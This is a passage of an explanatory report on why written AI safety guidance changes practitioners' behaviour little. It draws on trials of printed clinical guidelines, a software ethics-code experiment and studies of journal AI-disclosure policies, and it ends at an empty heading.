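# Why written AI safety guidance changes practice so little, and what spreads safe-use norms

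## What written AI guidance is and how a change in behaviour is measured

Written AI guidance is any document that recommends how to build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems safely but is not enforceable on its own. AI companies, governments, standards bodies and professional associations publish it for practitioners, the people who build, deploy or use AI systems at work. Practitioners range from an engineer who trains models to a nurse who asks a chatbot to shorten a discharge letter.

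Many people carry on much as before after guidance is issued. Researchers have studied the same problem for decades among doctors and nurses, and more recently among office workers whose employers train them to resist computer fraud. Most of the controlled evidence comes from those two fields. Anyone assessing what AI guidance achieves therefore has to rely on those studies and understand what their figures mean.

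### Usage policies, model cards and responsible-use guides

A usage policy is an AI company's rules for what customers may do with its models. For example, the current *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been in force since 12 November 2026. It applies to anyone who submits an input, including a person typing into the Claude app, a developer whose software calls the model, a firm that buys access through a cloud provider, and that firm's own customers.

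Everyone must follow a list of prohibitions covering weapons development, malware, election deception and much else. When users rely on Claude for advice or decisions in fields such as medicine, credit, housing or hiring, a qualified person with authority to change the output must review it before it reaches anyone who might rely on it. The user must also tell the individual concerned that AI helped produce it. If Claude controls machinery that could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it. Some rules apply to a type of product. For example, a company whose chatbot talks to the public must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, either at the start of each session or in the interface.

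Usage policies only partly fit the definition of written guidance, because the companies that write them also enforce them. Anthropic monitors use and may warn, throttle, suspend or cut off users it suspects of a breach. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, people who break the rules may also lose access. But the enforcement comes from the company's staff and software, and the text itself has no effect on a user who never reads it. This makes a policy's effect hard to measure, because a fall in misuse after its release may be due to better filters.

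A model card is a short document published with a model that states its intended uses, test results and limits. Its main readers are developers who build products on the model. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind describes its cards as a source of essential information, including known limitations and safety performance, and hopes they will help developers build more responsible applications. On 30 July, Google DeepMind (2026) published a card for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model that helps robots interpret their surroundings and detect whether a task has succeeded. The card lists these uses, but developers have to open the Gemini 3.5 Flash card to find the known limitations.

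Model cards contain few direct instructions. The company supplies facts and leaves developers to work out what to do about them, so a researcher studying whether developers "follow" a model card must first decide what counts as following it. Opening the card might count, and so might declining to use the model for a task beyond its stated limits, which is much harder to observe.

A responsible-use guide is published advice from a company, government or professional body on using or building AI safely. It typically uses "encourage" where a usage policy uses "must". One example is Google Cloud's *Responsible AI*, written for businesses that build on Google's models. In it, Google Cloud leaves customers to set safety filter thresholds to suit their business, encourages them to follow recommended practices on fairness, interpretability, privacy and security, and reminds them that they remain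 responsible for following its usage policies.

Governments write such guides too. The best-known American one is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who build AI in industry, reports that practitioners increasingly work this framework into their companies' own processes. It also describes product teams who said that Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a manual for designers, had shown them risks to customers that they had overlooked.

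### Norms and communities of practice

Written rules compete with unwritten norms, which are a group's shared expectations about how its members should behave. A descriptive norm is what people believe others around them do, and an injunctive norm is what they believe those others approve of. If an employer forbids staff to paste client data into a public chatbot, a new recruit may gather that colleagues would disapprove of doing it but that half of them do it anyway. The first belief discourages the recruit from breaking the rule, and the second encourages it. Either belief may be false. When people follow the rule unseen, their compliance doesn't strengthen the descriptive norm.

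In a study reviewed by Deng and colleagues, Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. By 2023, they perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. This looks like a change in an injunctive norm, but it doesn't show whether anyone built anything differently.

A community of practice is a group of people who do the same work and learn from one another how to do it. Members may share an employer or be connected only by a mailing list. Deng and colleagues cite work by Madaio and others in which AI practitioners learned responsible development skills on the job, from mentors, peers and communities of practice.

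### What medicine and security can lend

Clinicians make a good comparison because they are skilled, short of time and surrounded by written recommendations. Clinical guidelines recommend how to treat a condition on the basis of evidence, and much of what they recommend leaves a record that researchers can count, such as a prescription, a referral or a blood test. *Promoting professional behaviour change in healthcare* (Johnson and May, 2015) brings together 67 systematic reviews of studies on ways to change what health professionals do. The behaviours ranged from hand washing in hospitals to managing medicines in family practice.

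Medicine also has standard categories for ways of changing clinicians' practice. Johnson and May use a list from the Cochrane collaboration, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The list classes sending clinicians a guideline as distributing educational materials. Visits from a trained adviser, reminders, and audit and feedback are separate categories. Audit and feedback means measuring a professional's practice and showing them how it compares with a standard or their peers. Because researchers keep these categories apart, they can study what a document achieves by itself. When an AI company introduces a new policy, new filters and a new training course in the same month, researchers can't separate the policy's effect from the effects of the other two.

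Few studies of AI practitioners are controlled experiments. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues collected, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops and two were controlled experiments. The review covers peer-reviewed work up to August 2025 on people in the AI industry, so it would exclude an experiment on office workers who merely use a chatbot, and the true number of relevant experiments is higher than two.

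Security awareness training, in which employers teach staff to recognise fraudulent emails and handle passwords properly, resembles AI guidance in other ways. It is aimed at the whole workforce, concerns software, and usually forbids something convenient. Employers can also measure the behaviour, by sending staff harmless imitations of fraudulent emails and recording who clicks.

The comparison is weak in several places, most obviously because AI changes so quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September 2026, which is three versions of one product line in just over six weeks. A two-year trial of a blood pressure guideline can still concern the drugs that doctors prescribe when it ends, but a trial of advice about one chatbot's weaknesses might well outlast the chatbot. Publishers struggle to keep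 up as well. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the card for the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro, for known limitations.

Some AI guidance ages more slowly, though. Anthropic revises its usage policy once a year. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that Claude had taken on longer and more independent work since the last revision, and that most of the changes clarify existing rules. A list of tasks that a model gets wrong goes out of date as new models are released, but a duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI does not. Findings from medicine probably carry over better to lasting rules like this duty.

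AI guidance also rests on thinner evidence than medical guidance. The advice to take aspirin after a heart attack is backed by trials that counted deaths, whereas a fairness checklist is backed by expert judgement, and the engineer who skips it may have a judgement of their own. A rise in adherence, the share of occasions on which people do what the guidance recommends, is therefore weaker evidence of benefit in AI. In medicine, higher adherence usually means better care, though even there Johnson and May recorded improvements in practice separately from improvements in patients' outcomes. In AI, adherence could rise without reducing harm, and some practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed feared that documentation would decline into an exercise in compliance in this way.

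AI users are also often further from the harm they cause than clinicians are. A surgeon who skips a step sees the patient again, but a manager who lets a chatbot rank job applicants never meets the person it wrongly put at the bottom, and neither the manager nor the applicant may ever learn of the mistake. Security falls in between, since an employee who clicks on a fraudulent link sometimes hears about it within the hour. People who never see the results of ignoring a rule have less reason to follow it, so written guidance may change behaviour less among AI practitioners than among clinicians, though this is only a guess. AI use is easier to measure in one respect, because software can log nearly everything its users do, but the logs mostly belong to AI companies and employers who have no duty to share them.

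### Asking people and watching them

Researchers can measure adherence by asking people what they do or by observing them. Self-report is cheap and is the main source of knowledge about AI practitioners. But it predictably overstates adherence, because people forget their lapses and prefer answers that reflect well on them. New guidance can make this worse by teaching staff the right answer, so reported behaviour may improve while actual behaviour stays the same.

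Two studies in the review by Deng and colleagues show the difference between asking practitioners for their views and observing their work. Oldfield and co-authors surveyed practitioners in 2024 and found that a larger share of them considered fairness important than in a 2019 study by Holstein and others. The samples and designs differed, however, and the question concerned opinions. Kaur and co-authors observed data scientists using interpretability tools, programs meant to explain why a model gives the output it does. The data scientists put too much trust in charts they did not fully understand, and used them to explain away suspicious behaviour in the model. A questionnaire would probably have missed this, since people who misread a chart seldom know it.

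Compliance with some rules is much easier to observe than with others. An outsider could check the duty of disclosure in Anthropic's policy by opening a hundred chatbots built on Claude and counting how many identify themselves as AI. The duty of review is harder to check because review happens inside a firm, where a click on "approve" looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the output.

### Trials

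Even when researchers observe behaviour directly, they need a comparison to tell whether guidance changed it. If misuse falls in the month after a company issues a guide, the cause might be the guide, a frightening news story or a new version of the model. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who receives the guidance, so the two groups are alike on average in every other respect. Any difference in adherence then comes from either the guidance or chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

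A cluster-randomised trial randomly assigns whole groups, such as hospital wards, offices or software teams, to receive the guidance or to serve as the comparison. One reason is that a developer who receives a useful guide will forward it to colleagues, and if any of them are in the comparison group, the trial underestimates the guide's effect. Another reason is that norms belong to groups, so a trial that aims to change a norm has to treat the group as a unit.

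Clustering reduces statistical power because people in the same team resemble one another, so each additional member adds less information than the first. The usual correction divides the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ (rho) measures, from 0 to 1, how alike its members are. With 400 people in teams of 20 and a ρ of 0.05, the divisor is 1.95, so the trial provides about as much information as one with 205 unconnected people. Without this correction, the results will appear more certain than they are.

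### Percentage points and odds ratios

The simplest way to report a result is the percentage-point difference, the rate in one group minus the rate in another. If 50% of an untreated group and 60% of a treated group follow a recommendation, the difference is 10 percentage points. A press release might call the same result a 20% improvement, since 60 is a fifth more than 50, so it helps to check which figure is being reported. Some overviews don't report the size of an effect. Johnson and May mostly counted how many reviews had judged an approach successful, unsuccessful or unclear, which shows the direction of an effect but not its size. They call their conclusions indicative rather than definitive.

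Many trials report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, or p / (1 − p). At 50% adherence the odds are 0.5 / 0.5, which is 1. At 90% they are 0.9 / 0.1, which is 9. The odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other, so a value of 1 means no difference. To turn it back into a rate, multiply the starting odds by the odds ratio and divide the result by itself plus one. Here is an odds ratio of 1.5 at three starting points:

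| Adherence at the start | Starting odds | Odds × 1.5 | New adherence | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.17 | 14.3% | 4.3 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 13.5 | 93.1% | 3.1 |

An odds ratio of 1.5 means a gain of about 10 percentage points when the starting rate is near 50%, and much less when it is near 0% or 100%. Readers often take it to mean "half as likely again", which would move 50% to 75%.

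A small gain in adherence can still matter when adherence is already high. At 90% adherence, there are 100 lapses in 1,000 occasions, and an odds ratio of 1.5 cuts them by nearly a third, to 69. At 50% adherence, the same odds ratio cuts lapses by a fifth, from 500 to 400. Avoiding 31 lapses may be well worth the effort for a recommendation on drug doses, where a single lapse can injure someone. If few people follow a rule to begin with, the same odds ratio still leaves most people not following it.

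## How much a document changes behaviour on its own

Medical researchers have tested the effects of documents more often than anyone else, usually by sending written advice to some clinicians and not to others. The largest summary of this work is *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health*, which Cochrane last updated in 2020. The materials include clinical guidelines, journal articles and monographs. All the readers were health professionals, so the results apply to AI practitioners only by analogy.

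The reviewers found 84 studies, including 32 trials that randomly assigned professionals or whole practices. Nearly all the others tracked a behaviour over time to see whether it changed after the document came out. In the randomised trials that recorded whether professionals did what was recommended, the median gain was 4 percentage points, and the middle half of the trials fell between 1 and 9 points.

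Many trials measured several behaviours, so the reviewers took the median result within each trial and then the median across trials. A trial of forty doctors therefore counts as much as one of four thousand. The range of 1 to 9 points shows how much results varied between trials, not the margin of error around the 4-point median.

The effect on patients was smaller, with a median difference in outcomes of 2 points, and the reviewers concluded that printed materials probably make little or no difference to health. They rated the evidence on both practice and patients as moderately certain, although half of the randomised trials were at risk of selection bias, meaning that the groups may have differed from the start.

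AI guidance mostly appears on a screen, so it would help to know whether the medium affects how well people follow it. The reviewers found one randomised trial comparing computerised and printed guidelines, with 139 professionals, in which the computerised version did 2 points worse. They rated this evidence as low certainty. The trial gives no reason to think that moving a guideline online makes people follow it more, but it is too small to settle the question.

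### Why reviewers disagree

Reviewers have reached different conclusions about printed materials. They found little or no effect in 1998, a median gain of 8.1 points in 2004, no effect in 2015, and a modest gain in the 2020 Cochrane update (Howie, Klar and colleagues, 2021, *Printed educational materials directed at Ontario family physicians do not improve adherence*).

Part of the disagreement comes from method. *Printed educational messages aimed at family practitioners fail to increase retinal screening* (Zwarenstein, Shiller and colleagues, 2014) describes an early review that counted how many trials had reached statistical significance. None of the few trials had, so the reviewers concluded that printed materials did not work. But a small trial can easily miss a small gain. Later reviewers summarised the size of the effects instead and found a median gain of 4.9 points, and an update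 with more studies put it at 2.

*What is the effectiveness of printed educational materials* (Grudniewicz, Kealy and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 40 studies, all of primary care doctors, and combined 26 of them in eight analyses. None of the analyses showed a significant effect on doctors' knowledge, their behaviour or their patients. The largest analysis of behaviour covered nine studies and about 3.3 million patients. It found a relative risk (the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other) of 0.99, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.01. Even the top of that interval would mean a gain of no more than one percentage point.

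This is hard to reconcile with a gain of 4 points, at least for family doctors. Grudniewicz and colleagues suggest that the gains in the 2012 edition of the Cochrane review came from specialists. They also think the review's way of combining several outcomes per study may have inflated the result. Another likely reason is that a pooled analysis gives large trials more weight, while Cochrane's median counts every trial equally. Small trials often report bigger gains than large ones, which would make the median higher than the pooled result.

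Their result doesn't rule out a small effect, though. Six of the eight analyses included three studies or fewer, which is too few to detect one. In the 14 studies that they couldn't pool, 14 of 71 outcomes improved significantly, where chance alone would produce about two. Outcomes from the same study tend to move together, so this is weaker evidence than 14 independent improvements would be. Only nine of the 40 studies measured things like whether doctors received or read the material.

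Documents may teach better than they change practice, but the evidence for that is also weak. *'It depends'*, an overview of 86 systematic reviews, describes a review in which emergency nurses learned from written self-study materials. Most of the studies in that review were small, and many relied on the nurses' own assessments.

### Three trials in Ontario

Three large trials in Ontario, Canada, are probably the best test of mailed guidance. All three dealt with diabetes care by family doctors, and the researchers took most of their results from provincial insurance and prescription records, so they didn't have to rely on doctors' accounts of their own practice.

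| Trial | Practices randomised | Patients | Behaviour | Rate without the material | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwarenstein and colleagues | 4,282 | 179,833 | Eye examination within 90 days of a visit | 31.6% | 31.2% to 32.8% |
| Howie and colleagues | 4,231 | 185,526 | New or stronger heart-protecting drug within a year | 46.4% | 45.5% to 46.2% |
| Shah and colleagues | 4,007 | 933,789 | Electrocardiogram within ten months | 40.2% | 38.8% |

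Diabetes can cause blindness, and regular eye examinations, which were free to patients with diabetes in Ontario, prevent most of it. In 2005 Zwarenstein and colleagues sent Ontario doctors a message about this with a professional newsletter. Some received a postcard-sized instruction stapled to the front, some a two-page article, and some both. Some also received a pad of reminder slips to hand to patients. None of the versions made a detectable difference to examination rates, and the confidence interval for the fullest package ran from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.1.

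Zwarenstein and colleagues think doctors probably read the message. They cite a 1997 telephone survey of 500 Ontario physicians, in which 71% recalled receiving the newsletter and 53% of those read most or all issues. But that means fewer than four in ten were regular readers, and the survey was eight years old by the time of the trial.

Howie and colleagues used the same newsletter to urge doctors to prescribe more blood pressure and cholesterol drugs to older patients with diabetes. The odds ratios were 1.01 for the short message and 0.99 for the long one. The upper end of the confidence interval for the short message was 1.04, which would be a gain of about one percentage point from a starting rate of 46%. Howie and colleagues can't tell whether doctors left the envelope unopened, skipped the message, or read it and didn't change their prescribing.

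*Effect of an Educational Toolkit on Quality of Care* (Shah, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2014) tested a brightly coloured box that the Canadian Diabetes Association mailed to doctors, containing a summary of its new guidelines, a laminated card and tear-off sheets for patients. Ten months later, 2.5% of patients had died or had a heart attack, both in the practices that got the box and in those that didn't. Four secondary results were significantly worse in the practices that got it. In a smaller sample of patient charts, for example, 52.8% of their patients reached their blood pressure target, against 63.5% in the other practices.

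Shah and colleagues warn that these findings could be due to chance, because they tested more than two dozen outcomes. They also speculate that a box from a diabetes charity may have drawn doctors' attention towards diabetes and away from the heart. In the chart sample, about nine in ten patients in both groups were already taking statins, so there was little room for improvement on that measure.

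*Pragmatic trials and implementation science* uses the eye examination trial to consider whether such findings apply generally or only to the case studied. Zwarenstein and colleagues limited their advice to eye screening, whereas Howie and colleagues, after three messages from the same programme had failed, suggested that the whole approach could perhaps be abandoned. The narrower reading is safer because all the messages in that programme went to one group of doctors in one province through one newsletter.

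### Software developers and a code of ethics

An experiment on software developers comes closer to AI. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computing, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

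Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios, most of them based on dilemmas that developers had posted online, and chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

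The code made no significant difference to responses in any scenario, among either students or professionals. One scenario, which resembled a lawsuit in which the self-driving car company Waymo accused a former engineer of taking its files, asked participants whether they would copy data to a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose to copy the data, as did six of the 56 who didn't see it. Excluding the two students who had spent very little time on the page showing the code did not change the results.

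The experiment was too small to detect an effect like the one printed materials have in medicine. With groups of 49 and 56, and half of the control group choosing a given answer, the researchers would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 27 percentage points or more. Detecting a 4-point difference would have required roughly 2,450 people in each group. The result counts against a large effect, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

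The comparison group also weakens the contrast, because its members had just read that their employer cared about ethics. The experiment compared a detailed code with a general statement of principle, and the general statement may have some of the same effects.

Scenarios can show whether a document changes what people think they ought to do, because everyone faces the same choice and the researchers can vary one thing at a time. But McNamara and colleagues point out that they measured intentions. Nobody in the experiment had a deadline or an angry manager. A code might be useful in just that situation, by giving an employee a reason to refuse an order, and a questionnaire can't detect that. A questionnaire may also overstate good behaviour, since participants face no consequences for choosing the honest answer. Among earlier experiments in business settings, several found fewer unethical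 choices when a code was present, and others found no effect.

Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's engineers wrote software to cheat emissions tests, and none of them was willing to write test-evading software in a similar scenario. Students who didn't mention it were more likely to be willing. But the researchers didn't choose who knew the story, and students who follow such news may already be more cautious.

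### Journals' rules on AI-assisted writing

The largest study of written rules about AI covers researchers who use chatbots to help write papers. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals and analysed 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. *PNAS* published the study in February 2026.

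About 70% of the journals had a policy on AI use in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose it, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without disclosure. The researchers could not identify a policy at the other 1,529. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

To estimate the amount of AI-assisted writing, He and Bu compared the adjectives in abstracts with patterns typical of human and AI text. This method gives an estimate for a group of papers but can't identify individual ones. The share of AI content rose from 2023 onwards in journals with and without policies. Monthly growth was slightly slower with a policy, averaging 0.042 on a logarithmic scale compared with 0.059 without, but the difference was not significant. Although the data covered millions of papers, the test compared only a few dozen monthly figures for each group, so it could have missed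 a modest difference.

Nearly all of the policies allow AI, and almost 97% of the journals that allow it accept its use for writing and editing. An author who polishes a paper with a chatbot and discloses it has followed the policy and also added to the growth, so equal growth isn't evidence that authors ignored the rules.

Disclosure is therefore the better measure of adherence. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with writing. In early 2025 they estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. Some authors may have disclosed their use in a cover letter or submission form, which a search of published papers would miss.

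The disclosure rate did rise, from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, and He and Bu suggest that policies may be moving some researchers towards openness. But these percentages represent very few papers. The sample had about 10,000 papers per quarter in 2023, so 0.01% is one paper, and it had only 4,513 papers from 2025, so 0.43% is at most 19. AI use also grew over this period, so disclosures would have risen even if authors had become no more willing to disclose. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), a paper on AI and scholarly judgement, also notes that He and Bu's analysis does not establish that policies caused the rise.

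He and Bu also report that two thirds of the disclosing papers, about 51 of 76, appeared in journals with policies. About 70% of the journals had a policy, so if policies had no effect and papers were spread evenly across journals, about 53 of the disclosures would come from journals with one. With so few papers, the margin of error is around 11 percentage points either way, so the figure neither shows a benefit from policies nor rules one out. A fairer comparison would use the share of all papers that appeared in journals with policies, which may differ from the share of journals because the full-text sample leans heavily towards open-access titles.

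The authors acknowledge several other limits:

- Their detection method can mistake formulaic technical prose, or the English of non-native speakers, for AI text.
- They can't tell light polishing from wholesale generation, so they can't check whether a rule that allows only polishing works.
- They don't know when each journal adopted its policy. Some policies may be very recent, and papers take months or longer to appear in print.

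The missing policy start dates matter most. With them, He and Bu could have compared each journal before and after its policy began, using journals without a policy as a control. Without them, the study can't rule out that some papers in the "policy" group were published before their journal had a policy.

### Later counts of disclosure

Later studies found far higher disclosure rates in other settings. *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, a published reply by the researchers who did one of the counts, reports disclosure rates of up to 6% for submissions to the *JAMA* family of medical journals and 5.7% for submissions to 49 *BMJ* journals in 2024. He and Bu counted published papers rather than submissions, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

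Disclosure rates are much higher at computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, and in 40% of the 3,216 papers accepted at the language technology conference EMNLP 2025. ICLR encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use, and EMNLP let them disclose it in a submission checklist. The rate probably depends a great deal on whether someone asks authors at the right moment, though computer scientists may also be more willing to admit to AI use. There was no comparison group without a policy, so the effect of the policies themselves is unknown.

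Disclosure statements can be common and still be uninformative. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 computer science researchers, and 71% of them expected a disclosure to include a statement that the authors take responsibility for the work. Only 23% of the ICLR disclosures and 2% of the EMNLP ones included one. One identical disclosure appeared in 95 ICLR submissions with no authors in common, and a detection tool flagged its text as AI-generated. These authors had complied with the policy, but their disclosures gave readers almost no information about how they had used AI.

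Only 35 of the 65 leading conferences that Mohapatra and Pruthi checked had a disclosure policy. None of the four large professional societies whose policies they examined specified what a disclosure should contain, so someone who wants to follow the rules may not know how.

### What "fails" can fairly mean

Most of the policies that He and Bu's title describes as failing to curb AI writing were meant to get it disclosed, not to curb it. Disclosure was very poor at first, and nobody has yet shown how much of the later improvement is due to the written rule. Printed materials in medicine have a small effect on average, so "fails" is too strong as a general verdict on them, though in the large Ontario trials the effect was too small to detect.

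Small effects can be worth having when they cost almost nothing. Zwarenstein and colleagues calculated that a gain of 5 percentage points in eye screening, for the price of a letter to each doctor, would prevent blindness in more than 100 people in Ontario every year. They didn't achieve that gain, but the reasoning holds. If an AI company's guide reached 10,000 people who each faced a risky decision ten times a year, a gain of 4 points would change 4,000 decisions a year. Nobody knows whether AI guidance achieves 4 points, and its low cost becomes a problem if a publisher treats the document as the whole job, since reminders, defaults and respected colleagues may achieve more.

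Documents seem to work best when the advice is simple and the reader wants it. Johnson and May cite reviews in which written guidance alone helped intensive care staff take patients off ventilators and doctors decide whom to refer for surgery, while two reviews of primary care found no clear benefit. Grudniewicz and colleagues describe a trial in which chest X-ray guidelines for English family doctors improved all four measured outcomes. In each successful case, the document covered a decision that clinicians already had to make. But the Ontario eye message was also simple, and doctors only had to recommend a free test, so simplicity is not enough. Cochrane's reviewers looked for features that make some documents work better than others and couldn't identify any.

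## The steps between publishing guidance and following it

The Ontario newsletter trials couldn't show at which step the newsletters failed to influence doctors, and the remedy depends on the step. A better envelope might get more doctors to open the newsletter, but it wouldn't persuade those who read it and disagreed.

In 1996 Pathman and colleagues proposed a model that divides the route from publication to practice into four steps: awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence. Doctors must know that a recommendation exists, agree with it, decide that it is appropriate and feasible in their own practice, and then follow it for the right patients at the right time. The model applies easily to AI guidance. An employee who knows the rule that a person must check a chatbot's summaries, thinks it sensible and intends to follow it, but sends one out unread on a busy Friday, has completed the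 first three steps and failed at adherence.

*Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines* (Mickan, Burls and Glasziou, 2011) reviewed 11 studies that had measured doctors' progress through these steps for 29 recommendations. Doctors dropped out at every step, and median adherence was 34%. With drug recommendations, doctors mostly knew the advice, and the biggest drop came between deciding to follow it and doing so. With recommendations on medical management, the biggest drop came between knowing the advice and agreeing with it. Because both drops came after doctors knew the advice, more publicity would not have helped much.

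### Multiplying the steps

An example with invented rates shows how the losses compound. Suppose that 90% of practitioners know about a rule, 80% of those who know it agree with it, 70% of those who agree adopt it, and 60% of those who adopt it adhere to it. Overall adherence is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 30%, even though most people who reach each step get through it.

The table changes one step at a time and holds the others fixed. If the publisher reaches everybody, so awareness is 100%, adherence rises only to about 34%. Raising the last step from 60% to 80% brings adherence to about 40%.

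| Step | Starting rate | Overall adherence if this step gains 10 points | Overall adherence if this step reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 90% | 33.6% | 33.6% |
| Agreement | 80% | 34.0% | 37.8% |
| Adoption | 70% | 34.6% | 43.2% |
| Adherence | 60% | 35.3% | 50.4% |

A ten-point improvement helps most at the weakest step, because it is a larger proportion of a smaller rate. But even if everyone who reached the last step completed it, half of the practitioners would still not follow the rule. Making every practitioner aware of the rule would raise the share who follow it by about 3 points, close to the median gain of 4 points that Cochrane's reviewers found for printed materials. The match is a coincidence, since the rates here are made up, but the example shows how a document could inform every reader and still change practice very little.

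Multiplying the rates for each step assumes that each rate covers only the people who passed the previous step. Surveys usually report the share of all respondents who agree or adopt, and multiplying those figures would count the same losses several times. The calculation also assumes that people take the steps in order and that improving one step leaves the others unchanged. The last assumption probably overstates the effect of publicity campaigns. People who still haven't heard of a rule after a year may be less interested in it than those who found it in the first week, so fewer of them would agree with it.

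Some guidance also depends on more than one person following it. In *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, Scott and Glasziou (2012) include a step after the doctor, in which the patient may or may not take the treatment. Similarly, an AI company often has to persuade a developer and then the developer's customers. If 30% of developers build a recommendation into their product's instructions and 30% of those products' users follow them, only 9% of all users follow the recommendation.

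### What surveys of doctors found

*Adherence of doctors to hypertension clinical guidelines in academy charity teaching hospital* (Abdelgadir, Elfadul and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 150 doctors at one teaching hospital in Khartoum, Sudan. Of these, 92% knew of the major guidelines on high blood pressure, but only 38% scored as highly adherent. If the other 8% had also known of the guidelines and followed them at the same rate as their colleagues, about 41% would have been highly adherent.

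The 38% is the share of doctors who counted as highly adherent, not the rate at which they followed the guidance on each occasion. Doctors reported on 13 practices, such as testing blood sugar every year, and needed at least 12 of the 19 available points, so they could miss a third of the points and still count as highly adherent. Nobody checked patients' records, so the true figure may well be lower. Experience also mattered. Of the 13 consultants, 8 were highly adherent, compared with 6 of the 41 house officers, the most junior group.

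Many of the doctors knew about the guidelines, but about 65% said that they couldn't get hold of them. Evidently, many of the "aware" doctors had heard of a document but didn't have it to hand. Their other explanations included pressure from patients (45%) and too much information in the guidelines (a third). Only 9% disagreed with specific guidelines.

In *Awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence to type 2 diabetes mellitus guidelines*, Widyahening, van der Graaf and colleagues (2014) surveyed 399 Indonesian general practitioners at a conference. Of the 383 who answered the question about the national diabetes guideline, 89% had heard of it. But 36% had never had a copy, 20% had a copy but hadn't read it, and only about a third had read it and put it into practice.

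Their results also show that people can skip the agreement step. Only 41% of the doctors agreed that one blood sugar test, taken at any time of day, was enough to diagnose a patient with classic symptoms of diabetes, but at least 48% used the test that way more than half of the time. Most thought a fasting test was better, but a test that needs no fasting is easier to arrange. More doctors also prescribed the recommended drug than agreed with the recommendation, perhaps because health centres seldom stocked the alternatives. The four-step model can't represent people following guidance because of convenience or supply rather than agreement.

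Some guidelines do much better than 34%. *Pediatric head injury guideline use in Sweden* reports that 76% of respondents regularly used a guideline on children's head injuries, though little had been done to promote it beyond publishing it. The researchers suggest this was because it had no validated rival in Scandinavia and appeared in the most common national journal and on the web tool that doctors used most. Dutch general practitioners in *Perceived barriers to guideline adherence* estimated their own adherence to their national guidelines at 77% on average. Both figures are self-reported, so they may be too high. Still, the Swedish example suggests that publication alone can be enough when there is one trusted document where people already look. Few people who use AI at work are in that position, since their employer, the company that made the model and their professional body may each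 have issued advice.

### Seven barriers

Pathman's model shows where people drop out, but not why. The best-known list of reasons comes from *Why Don't Physicians Follow Clinical Practice Guidelines?* (Cabana, Rand and colleagues, 1999), a review of 76 articles. The articles included 120 surveys, with 293 questions for doctors about possible barriers. Cabana and colleagues sorted the answers into seven types. The AI examples in the table are invented.

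| Barrier | What it means | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of awareness | The doctor doesn't know that the guideline exists | A designer has never heard of the firm's AI policy |
| Lack of familiarity | The doctor knows it exists but not what it recommends | A manager remembers the policy but not the rule on client data |
| Lack of agreement | The doctor thinks it is wrong, too rigid or unsuited to their patients | An engineer thinks fairness tests are irrelevant to a stock forecast |
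| Lack of self-efficacy | The doctor doubts that they can do it | An analyst doesn't know how to test a model for bias |
| Lack of outcome expectancy | The doctor doubts that it will help | A lawyer thinks a disclosure notice protects nobody |
| Inertia of previous practice | Habit wins | A writer pastes in the whole file, as always |
| External barriers | Patients, the workplace or the guideline itself get in the way | The approved tool can't open the file |

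Across surveys, a median of about 55% of doctors were unaware of the guideline and 57% were unfamiliar with its contents. The medians were 42% for inertia, 26% for doubts about the outcome and 13% for doctors' doubts about their own ability. These figures come from different surveys about different guidelines, so they can't be used to rank the barriers. Unawareness alone ranged from 1% to 84% of doctors.

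The doctors also objected more to guidelines in general than to specific ones. At least a tenth of them agreed with the objection in 41 of 43 questions about guidelines in general, but in only 29 of 47 questions about specific guidelines. An employee who complains about "AI policies" might therefore agree with most of the rules in a particular policy.

Of the 120 surveys, 70 asked about only one type of barrier and none asked about more than five. Researchers who ask only about awareness can't find other barriers. Only three surveys measured both awareness and familiarity, and in all three more doctors were unfamiliar with the guideline than unaware of it.

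### AI practitioners

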